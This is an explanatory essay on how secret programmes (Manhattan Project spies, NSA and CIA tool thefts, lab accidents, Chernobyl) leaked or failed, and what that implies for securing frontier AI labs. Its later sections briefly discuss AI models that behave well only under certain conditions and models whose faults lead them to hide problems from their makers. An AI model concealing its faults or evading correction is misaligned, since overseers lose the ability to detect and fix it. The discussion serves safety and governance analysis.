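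Theodore Hall, a physicist whom the Manhattan Project had hired at 18, approached the Soviets in November 1944. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him. The Los Angeles Times obituary *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) attributes this to a lack of evidence. The Energy Department history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI) adds that the government would not reveal its Venona codebreaking programme in court.

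The department's historians estimate that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviet Union tested in 1949 had virtually the same design as the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. The historians also doubt that anyone could have kept the spies out, given the size of the Soviet network and the number of Americans who sympathised with communism. Most of the spies volunteered out of political belief, not for money. Fuchs, Hall and a third spy, the machinist David Greenglass, were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing that the others were spies.

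Dividing knowledge limited the damage that junior staff could do. Oscar Seborer, an electrical technician, probably knew a lot about the bomb's firing circuit but had only a limited view of the whole. Fuchs had helped to design the bomb and knew as much about it as anyone, so his information was almost certainly the most useful, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021).

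Britain responded to Klaus Fuchs's spying with positive vetting, which meant actively investigating people in atomic work. Some innocent scientists lost access to classified research under the tighter rules, and MI5 kept Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for years.

### The NSA's and CIA's hacking tools

The NSA used a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. Some of its staff thought the flaw was too powerful to keep from Microsoft, while others regarded telling the company as "disarmament", according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017). The agency was supposed to have tightened its security after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of its documents in 2013. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that it had only partly done so and had not, for example, consistently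 locked its server racks.

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools online. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and a month later the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. The security company mnemonic (2017) reported that attackers had installed a companion tool on more than 200,000 machines by 25 April. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017), and the NotPetya attack followed in June. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England. A former White House official put the cost of NotPetya at about $10 billion.

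The patch was available two months before WannaCry, so organisations that had not installed it share the blame. The public still does not know how the NSA lost the tools. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, which suggests that the thief had held them for about three years. The security company Symantec later found that Chinese hackers had used a version of one tool months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, perhaps after capturing it in an NSA attack on their own computers. If so, even perfectly secure storage would not have been enough, because the NSA also exposed its tools by using them. The rules that the government published in November 2017 for deciding which flaws to disclose do not make its storage safer.

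In spring 2016, a CIA employee stole the agency's hacking tools by copying between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from the network where its programmers built them. WikiLeaks began publishing some of the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A partly declassified internal review, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and describes daily security in the programmers' unit as "woefully lax".

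The network had passed the CIA's own accreditation and met every requirement then in force, but those requirements did not include monitoring what users did. Staff shared administrators' passwords, nothing effective stopped them from copying files to portable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments. The task force blamed a culture that had put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. It also found that the medical, personnel and security offices had not combined what they knew about possible insider threats. The task force wrote that "we might still be unaware of the loss" if the thief had given the material to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

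The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the collection's folder of finished tools, because it was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to take out.

After CIA employee Joshua Schulte leaked the agency's hacking tools, a task force recommended strict need-to-know access and separate storage for the most dangerous ones. In 2020 Senator Ron Wyden complained that the agency was still behind on basic protections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”*. A court later sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes.

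### The Air National Guard leak

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician at an air base in Massachusetts, had a Top Secret clearance and worked in a SCIF, a secure area for handling classified intelligence. From 2022 he shared classified information with an online chat group, first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of printed documents. Officials noticed in April 2023, after the photographs had spread to larger sites. The photographs revealed details of Ukraine's defences and of American spying on allies.

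The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's supervisors had seen him more than once looking at intelligence he did not need for his job. Some deliberately left details out of their reports because they feared that security officials would overreact. The technicians who maintained the system could read most of what was on it, so the need-to-know rule depended on their restraint. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and temporarily took the unit off intelligence work. Teixeira received 15 years in prison.

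### Accidents and misuse in biological laboratories

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody had recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery with no filter in place. His account is second-hand, as he was not there. The evidence that the spores came from the laboratory is much stronger. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it.

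According to Alibek, the laboratory discovered the missing filter within hours, but the city's doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients. A pathologist identified anthrax only after about a week. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two pathologists hid tissue samples that later helped to show what had happened. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, 13 years after the release, that the military was responsible. The weapons programme meanwhile moved production to a remote site in Kazakhstan.

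The anthrax letter attacks of 2001 killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the genetic evidence supported a link to the flask but could not prove it, and GAO criticised the FBI's testing methods in 2014. Other people had access to the flask, and some of its contents had gone to another laboratory, so the evidence that the spores came from an Army stock is stronger than the evidence about who posted them.

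If the FBI was right, the laboratory's locks could not have stopped Ivins, because he was authorised to be there. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his mental health history should have disqualified him. The Army tightened its checks on people who handled pathogens, and in 2009 the laboratory counted its stock and found more than 9,000 vials that were not recorded in its database.

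The failures of 2014 happened at civilian federal laboratories that were guarded but not secret. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead to colleagues with less protective equipment. This may have exposed more than 70 people, none of whom fell ill. Another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain and sent it to the Agriculture Department, whose scientists discovered the problem when their chickens died. The CDC's leaders did not hear about it for roughly six weeks. Government scientists in Maryland also found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom. The CDC closed its anthrax and flu laboratories involved in the incidents and temporarily stopped all shipments from its high-security laboratories.

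A year later a private company in Maryland discovered that an Army site in Utah had sent it live anthrax. The site had been making the same mistake for about a decade and had supplied nearly 200 laboratories. The company caught the error because it had the sample and tested it, which outsiders could not do at a sealed site.

### The reactor flaws behind Chernobyl

Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but the Soviet ministry responsible for its reactor design also built nuclear weapons. One dangerous feature of the design, called the RBMK, was that the water cooling the reactor also absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and boil more water.

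The other danger was in the control rods. Each had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a section of graphite, which absorbs very few. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, a 1.25-metre column of water remained under the graphite. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorbing section could take effect, and the reaction in the bottom of the reactor briefly grew stronger. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by raising the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

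In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad power station gave an early warning about the reactor design that Chernobyl also used. The staff at Chernobyl never learned the accident's nature and causes, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They did receive a new rule to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained inside it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the fatal test in 1986, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff understood the rule as a way to keep the power evenly spread. Dyatlov had an interest in saying so, but a Soviet commission agreed in 1991 that operators had no idea the number of rods also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. Like the workers at Oak Ridge, they had a safety rule without the physics behind it, and they broke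 the rule on the night of the 1986 accident.

Engineers measured the control-rod effect in 1983 at the Ignalina station in Lithuania. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, a page by the Chernobyl plant, says that tests on the plant's fourth reactor, which later exploded, also revealed the effect. The chief designer told the other stations and promised changes, but made none.

It is unclear how much secrecy contributed to this. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post that quotes a book, says the state kept reactor accidents secret, even from operators. The IAEA group instead blames poor communication, weak regulation and general neglect of safety, though it also faults the operators for improvising. Secrecy plausibly explains the silence about Leningrad, but it explains the control rod problem less well, because the designer circulated a warning and nobody acted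 on it.

Soviet officials concealed the flaw after the accident by leaving it out of the account they gave to foreign experts in August 1986. As a result, the IAEA group's first report put most of the blame on the operators, and the group did not correct this until 1992. By then the Soviet Union had fitted its RBMK reactors with redesigned rods, extra absorbers and a fast shutdown system that acted in under 2.5 seconds. The accident killed about 30 people within months and forced more than 100,000 from their homes. The number of later cancer deaths is still disputed.

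### Secrets that held

Some programmes kept their secrets. No German or Japanese spy got inside the Manhattan Project, although German physicists heard rumours of a bomb. But the secrecy itself alerted the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who wrote to Stalin in April 1942 because British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped appearing.

In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out that two people could communicate in code without first sharing a secret key. By 1974 two colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, had found practical methods. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, but academics in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. Secrecy therefore gave Britain a lead of a few years at most, and GCHQ made little use of it.

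Other famous secrets were kept better from the public than from the adversary. Thousands of people who broke German codes at Bletchley Park stayed silent until the 1970s, but one of them, John Cairncross, had passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. The American public learned about Venona, a US project to decode Soviet messages, in 1995, but a spy inside the codebreaking unit had told the Soviets about it in the 1940s.

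Secrecy has also been compatible with safe operation. The US Navy's reactors are highly classified, and the Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. It trains its operators thoroughly in how the reactors work, so they know the reasons for the rules they follow.

### Why the record is biased

People who guard a secret are often slow to discover that it has leaked. An official history written in 1944 concluded that prompt action had kept spies from getting any substantial information about the Manhattan Project, as Aftergood (2014) recounts in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, was working at Los Alamos that year.

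Governments also keep quiet about spies they have found. Scores of people whom Venona exposed never faced trial, because officials cared more about keeping the codebreaking secret than winning convictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Outed from the Cold*. The FBI learned about Seborer in 1955, but the public did not until 2019, when Klehr and Haynes published *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, based on a few dozen pages among tens of thousands in the bureau's files. Some Manhattan Project spies are still known only by code names. Russian memoirs from the 1990s also describe a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, whom Klehr and Haynes think was invented to protect Hall.

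Successful secrecy is just as hard to measure, because outsiders may never learn that a programme existed if it didn't leak. Suppose a government runs 100 secret programmes and 10 leak. If outsiders learn of four leaks and only 20 programmes, they will calculate a leak rate of 20%, twice the true rate. If they learn of the same four leaks but 80 programmes, they will calculate 5%, half the true rate. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, so researchers can use the record to study how secret sites fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

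### Comparison with companies and universities

Companies that make hacking tools have also had them stolen. In 2015 a hacker took more than 400 gigabytes of data, including source code, from Hacking Team, an Italian firm that sold spyware to governments. The loss contributed to the firm's downfall, and the police never caught the hacker, according to SC Media's *The enduring mystery of hacker Phineas Fisher* (2026). In October 2025 Peter Williams, a manager at a hacking-tool subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. Insiders at private firms can evidently go undetected for as long as those at the CIA.

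University laboratories have had accidents too. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that probably came from a laboratory in her building. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university failed to report it. An activist exposed the case about a year later by requesting the university's records. Nobody could have requested records from the secret Soviet laboratory at Sverdlovsk.

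There is little data for comparing government sites with university and private ones. USA Today reported in 2014 that American laboratories had notified regulators of more than 1,100 incidents involving dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2008 and 2012. But the government withheld the laboratories' names, so outsiders could not calculate separate rates for federal, university and private sites. The available cases do not show that government ownership makes leaks or accidents less likely.

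### Lessons for an AI site

A leak of model weights would be harder to undo than most of these losses. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design by 1945 but still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a weapon. Someone who stole a frontier model would need only enough computers to run it. Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but nobody could recall a stolen model. Late detection would therefore matter even more, because a thief could use the model freely for a year if the site took as long to notice the theft as the CIA did.

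The CIA's finished tools were probably safe partly because the folder holding them was so large. This supports the proposed limits on outgoing data and bans on portable devices, as long as the site enforces both. Neither measure would have stopped Fuchs, who could carry what he knew in his head.

The CIA's network also shows that accreditation guarantees little. A company's unaccredited system that records every access to the model weights might be safer than an accredited system that doesn't. The company would have to monitor administrators too, since Teixeira was a technician, and act on what it found.

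Vetting that focuses on debts and foreign relatives could miss the most likely kind of AI leaker, someone who leaks out of conviction. Fuchs believed that the Soviet Union had a right to know about the bomb. An AI researcher might similarly come to believe that no single government should control superintelligence, or that the public must hear about a danger, and could still pass a financial check.

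Staff need to know the reasons behind a warning, as both Chernobyl and Oak Ridge showed. If one team finds that a model behaves well only under certain conditions, every team running a related model needs to know those conditions and why they matter.

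## Whether secrecy makes AI research safer

A secret programme can withhold warnings from colleagues who need them and still fail to keep information from an enemy. Soviet officials did not tell the operators at Chernobyl about the Leningrad reactor accident, and the Manhattan Project failed to keep the bomb's design from Soviet spies. Secrecy could make AI research safer if a developer guards its model weights but reports its accidents publicly, and more dangerous if it publishes its methods but hides its accidents.

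### What to hide, and from whom

For a model dangerous enough to need a guarded site, a rough set of judgements might be:

| | Criminals | Rival developers | Rival states | Outside scientists | Overseers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hide | Hide | Hide | Supervised access | Supervised access | Hide |
| Training methods | Hide | Usually hide | Hide | Show what safety work needs | Show | Usually hide |
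| Capability levels | Makes little difference | Depends on the race | Depends on the race | Share | Share | Share in outline |
| Incidents | Hide the technique | Share the cause | Share the cause | Share in detail | Share in full | Share the cause |
| Safety findings | Share, unless they work as instructions for an attack | Share | Share | Share | Share | Share, with the same exception |

"Overseers" here means officials, legislators or auditors with the authority to question a developer. Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, since few people outside the site need a copy. It is nearly as easy to justify sharing safety findings, because a rival that learns how to detect deception in its own models becomes less dangerous to everybody.

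Capability levels are the hardest kind of information to decide whether to disclose. A criminal gains little from knowing that an unreleased model is excellent at hacking, but a rival learns that the goal is reachable and how far behind it is. The rival might then speed up its work or give up.

The columns also depend on each other. A developer that publishes a test score reveals it to the public and every foreign government at the same time. It can show something only to scientists or overseers, because they are few enough to vet and bind with confidentiality agreements, but each extra reader could leak it.

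### A lead that a developer can spend on caution

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if developers released their code and published freely about their algorithms. He expected this to make the last stage of the race to superintelligence much tighter. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in how much computing power and data they have, so more of them will be near the front.

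In a close race, the leading team cannot pause for safety work without losing its lead. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design and test, and that developers can only begin once the rest of the system works. If the leading team is nine months ahead because its methods are secret, it can do this work and still finish three months ahead. But if publishing its methods would cut its lead to three months, it would fall three months behind while doing the same work, and the new leader might be a team that skips it. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the work.

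Making a system safe may also make it worse at its job. Bostrom argues that if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead could use it and stay ahead. A team in a close race would lose even if the slowdown were temporary.

He gives less weight to the more obvious argument that publication speeds up the whole field and leaves less time to prepare. Publication probably does speed up the field, but he thinks a little more openness would change the pace only modestly. Safety research is probably fairly open already, so extra openness would speed it up less than the rest of AI research.

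Bostrom's argument applies mainly to the final stage. Methods that a company publishes many years earlier will have spread by then anyway, so the company loses little by being open early. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion when OpenAI was new. He wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still favoured sharing everything in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment.

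Bostrom points out that this plan undermines one of the main reasons for openness, which is to assure others that no small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. A company that can stop being open whenever it likes has given no such assurance. By 2026 leading developers expected to automate much of their own research within a few years, so the stage at which Bostrom and Sutskever favoured secrecy is probably close or already here. Their argument therefore supports keeping new training methods secret now. But secrecy only makes it easier for a developer to be cautious without falling behind, and the developer can just as easily use its lead to get further ahead.

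### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Information that a developer releases may help people misuse AI or protect against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which effect is larger. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the same thing without the scientists' help. If they would soon discover it anyway, publication helps them little and gives defenders time to prepare.

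Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed too many of their ideas about publication from computer security. When someone reveals a flaw in a program, the manufacturer can usually fix it and send the fix to customers, so disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. This may not hold for AI research. If a paper explains how to strip the safeguards from a model that a million people have already downloaded, nobody can repair all the copies. If the stripped model then helps somebody design a pathogen, the defence is a vaccine, which takes far longer to produce than a software patch.

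The attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July 2026 shows when disclosure works well. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a flaw that years of expert review had missed.

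The flaw was an unnoticed symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the researchers could exploit it to recover a secret key for HAWK-256, a reduced version that serves as a challenge for code-breakers, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stresses that the attack affected no system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the competition the next day, and a French programming news site's article, *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*, attributes the withdrawal to the flaw.

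Both of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favoured publication. The defence was complete and took almost no effort, because nobody had to replace anything. Someone else was also quite likely to find the flaw, since an intelligence service could easily spend $100,000, though it would also have needed a comparable model. If Anthropic had kept quiet, HAWK might have become a standard, and criminals or spies might have been the first to exploit the flaw.

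Anthropic published a second result at the same time, an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack worked on a version with seven. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks but still needed an impractical amount of data. Attackers could not use this result, so publishing it carried little risk.

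The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) describes weaknesses that were much harder to disclose because they affected encryption already in use. The companies withheld the methods. Publication was right for HAWK partly because nobody depended on it yet. A site with one disclosure policy for every discovery would have mishandled one of these cases.

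The HAWK case is also only partly a test of secrecy in AI research, because Anthropic disclosed a flaw in someone else's design, not a way to build better models. It is better evidence about the value of outside review. Anthropic could attack the scheme because HAWK's designers had published how it worked. If a government had developed HAWK in secret, its own staff would have had to find the flaw. However, openness did not guarantee discovery, since outside experts had studied the scheme for years without finding the flaw.

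### Fewer people to notice a mistake

If a site keeps its models secret, outside experts cannot make them safer or more capable. Bostrom suspects that safety loses more, because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability. Tests will show that a model cannot write working code, but a hidden fault may go undetected until it causes harm. People who work together and want their project to succeed may also come to share an optimistic view that outsiders can correct.

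Outsiders may also care more about safety relative to progress, since they do not profit from the project. But Bostrom adds that an exceptionally careful group might become less cautious by admitting less conscientious people.

Admitting more reviewers to a site makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but also that someone will leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault and a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year. Expanding from 30 insiders to 300 reviewers would raise the chance of catching the fault from 26% to 95%, and the chance of at least one leak that year from about 6% to about 45%.

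Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the extra 270 people see. A leak may do little harm, and could even help, if they see the developer's argument that the model is safe, but a single leak of the weights or the full training recipe could give the model to a rival. The calculation also depends on reviewers thinking independently. That is doubtful for insiders who share an employer, and HAWK's reviewers showed that it isn't always true of outsiders either.

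### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more urgent version of this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He estimates that three to nine months typically pass before the public hears of a new frontier ability. He predicts that the first developer to reach AGI will wait longer to disclose it, while using the system to automate its research and build even stronger ones. He expects its leaders to fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown.

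In that case only a few dozen people would judge whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy. An even smaller group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with less calculation and more speculation, because no known laws predict what goals a large model will learn.

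He distinguishes between faults that leave a model willing to let people correct it and faults that lead it to hide the problem from them. Developers can survive many failures if the models still accept correction, but one failure of the second kind could be catastrophic once the model is more capable than its makers and has broad permissions. Rushed development with few reviewers makes such a fault more likely to go unnoticed.

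Government involvement does not reassure Kokotajlo. He expects the company to bring in the White House early, because a president who already supports the project will see a later whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to invite many outside experts, since each one might leak. A government-run site would have the same incentives from the start.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind mainly because he came to think rivals were already going about as fast as they could. He also expects China to discover what is happening whether or not the American public does, and notes that the Manhattan Project was better hidden from Congress than from the Soviet Union.

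Kokotajlo proposes that once a model's test scores reach a certain level, the company should publish the results of its best internal models. It would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use those models under heavy monitoring, though he does not propose releasing the weights. The company would publish its case that the models are safe and allow employees to criticise that case in public. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for misalignment.

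One of several objections from readers of the essay was that internal scores, outside access and employees' comments would together reveal a great deal. Rivals would learn which research directions work and raise money more easily, and they could train their own models on the answers. These rivals include other American companies, which presumably have weaker spies than China and so would learn more from the disclosures. Another reader suggested in reply that people in the industry and its investors already know roughly what is going on, while the public and politicians can dismiss anything without an official source as hype.

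Another worry was misuse. Companies do not share versions of their models that lack safeguards, even with academics, which suggests that they see a real danger. The proposed remedy was to give each researcher a small allowance and have people use AI to help check about one in a thousand conversations. This might catch someone working persistently on a pathogen, but would probably miss a single dangerous question.

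One reader also asked who would benefit from a rule of openness, since information would ideally flow from reckless developers to careful ones and not the other way. If the developers that spend most on security also spend most on safety, mandatory disclosure could harm the careful ones more. Another reader objected that openness would not spread power as Kokotajlo hopes, because the people who train the system would still choose its goals, and a government that learned about it could take control.

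The most serious objection is that openness could speed up rivals, but this applies much more to outside access than to publishing a safety case. A company could publish its safety case and test scores, and give employees the right to speak, without giving 10,000 people anything to copy. Kokotajlo's change of mind rests on a fairly uncertain claim, since no one can observe how much faster a rival would go if it knew more.

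### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

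A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by giving up safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/µ. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the cases it would have won anyway,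 which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects cancel when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ reaches *en*.

The formulas for the overall risk of disaster are:

| What each team knows | If µ is small | If µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en), for µ below en | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ below en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
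| Every team's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ below e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing, because both choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1/3 (about 33%). If both know everything, it rises to 5/12 (about 42%).

Suppose, for example, that two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0. If each knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that number. The stronger team chooses 0.7 and wins, with a 30% risk of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can no longer safely choose 0.7. That would give it a score of 0.7, which the weaker team could beat with a safety level just below 0.3, and the weaker team would rather have a nearly 30% chance of success than let its enemy win. The stronger team must therefore cut its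 safety level to 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.0 that the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster doubles to 60%.

Knowing the weaker team's capability would have helped if it had been only 0.2. The stronger team would have seen that it had a lead of 1.2 and could choose complete safety and still win, instead of running a 30% risk. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, however, this knowledge does more harm in close races than good in one-sided ones, at least between enemies.

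Sharing information can lower the risk when teams are friendlier. If *e* is 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 5/9 (56%) when each team knows only its own capability, but 5/12 (42%) when both teams also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share this information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, and to keep it private when either is higher.

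For a secure site, the useful comparison is between a team that knows only its own capability and one that knows every team's. In the model, it is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, but no security rule could achieve this because developers constantly test their own systems. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably argue that teams did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

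The benefit of secrecy also nearly disappears when many teams compete. With five teams and the same *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is about 67% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. Reducing five teams to two would lower it to between 33% and 42%, so in this case the number of teams affects the risk far more than what they know about each other. That favours merging projects, provided this does not make the remaining rivals more hostile.

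### When rivals cannot see each other

In the race model, teams know the true odds even when they don't know a rival's capability. Real governments can be badly wrong, as the Americans were about the German bomb. If the stronger team in the one-sided example wrongly believed that its rival was only 0.4 behind, it would cut its safety to 0.4 and run a needless 60% risk, a mistake that disclosure would prevent.

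Secrecy may also increase enmity, which is held constant in the model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that locking up knowledge can get in the way of building trust. At µ = 1, two open teams with *e* = 0.5 face a 42% risk. If secrecy made them so suspicious that *e* rose to 1, the risk would be 67%. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, but they show that added enmity could easily outweigh a small benefit from hiding capabilities.

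More recent work on relations between states gives another reason to let rivals see some of the research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing. A country that cannot see its rival's progress does not know when to object, and might attack on suspicion.

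Such a project would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to watch it and, if necessary, disrupt it. A site built to SL5, the level meant to resist the most capable states, would be designed to prevent both. Its government would have to give rivals another way to monitor the work, such as inspections or published measurements. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, do not recommend mutual sabotage, which they think carries a high risk of war. They would rather halt frontier development by international agreement.

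They also rate an American national project as having a low risk of misuse but a high risk of humans losing control of AI. Both ratings are consistent with the table of what to hide. Guarding weights keeps a dangerous model from terrorists, but it does not make the model behave as its developers intend. It can also exclude some of the people who would notice when the model behaves otherwise.

### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

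METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

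METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and its stated purpose was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

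Bostrom's argument about leads supports some of this. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a rival catch up, leaving the company less time to be careful. But the redactions also hid the evidence from outside scientists. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. A larger group of readers would help most with this kind of evidence.

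The evidence that remained leaves much room for disagreement. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capability, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers cannot tell from these figures alone whether the pace of research has risen slightly or almost tripled.

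In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. A government would need that analysis to judge how much time it had left. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them, but argues that Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include models that Anthropic has not released. People who see only public models could therefore conclude that little has changed, which is close to what Kokotajlo feared.

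Some of what Anthropic withheld had no obvious value to a competitor. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

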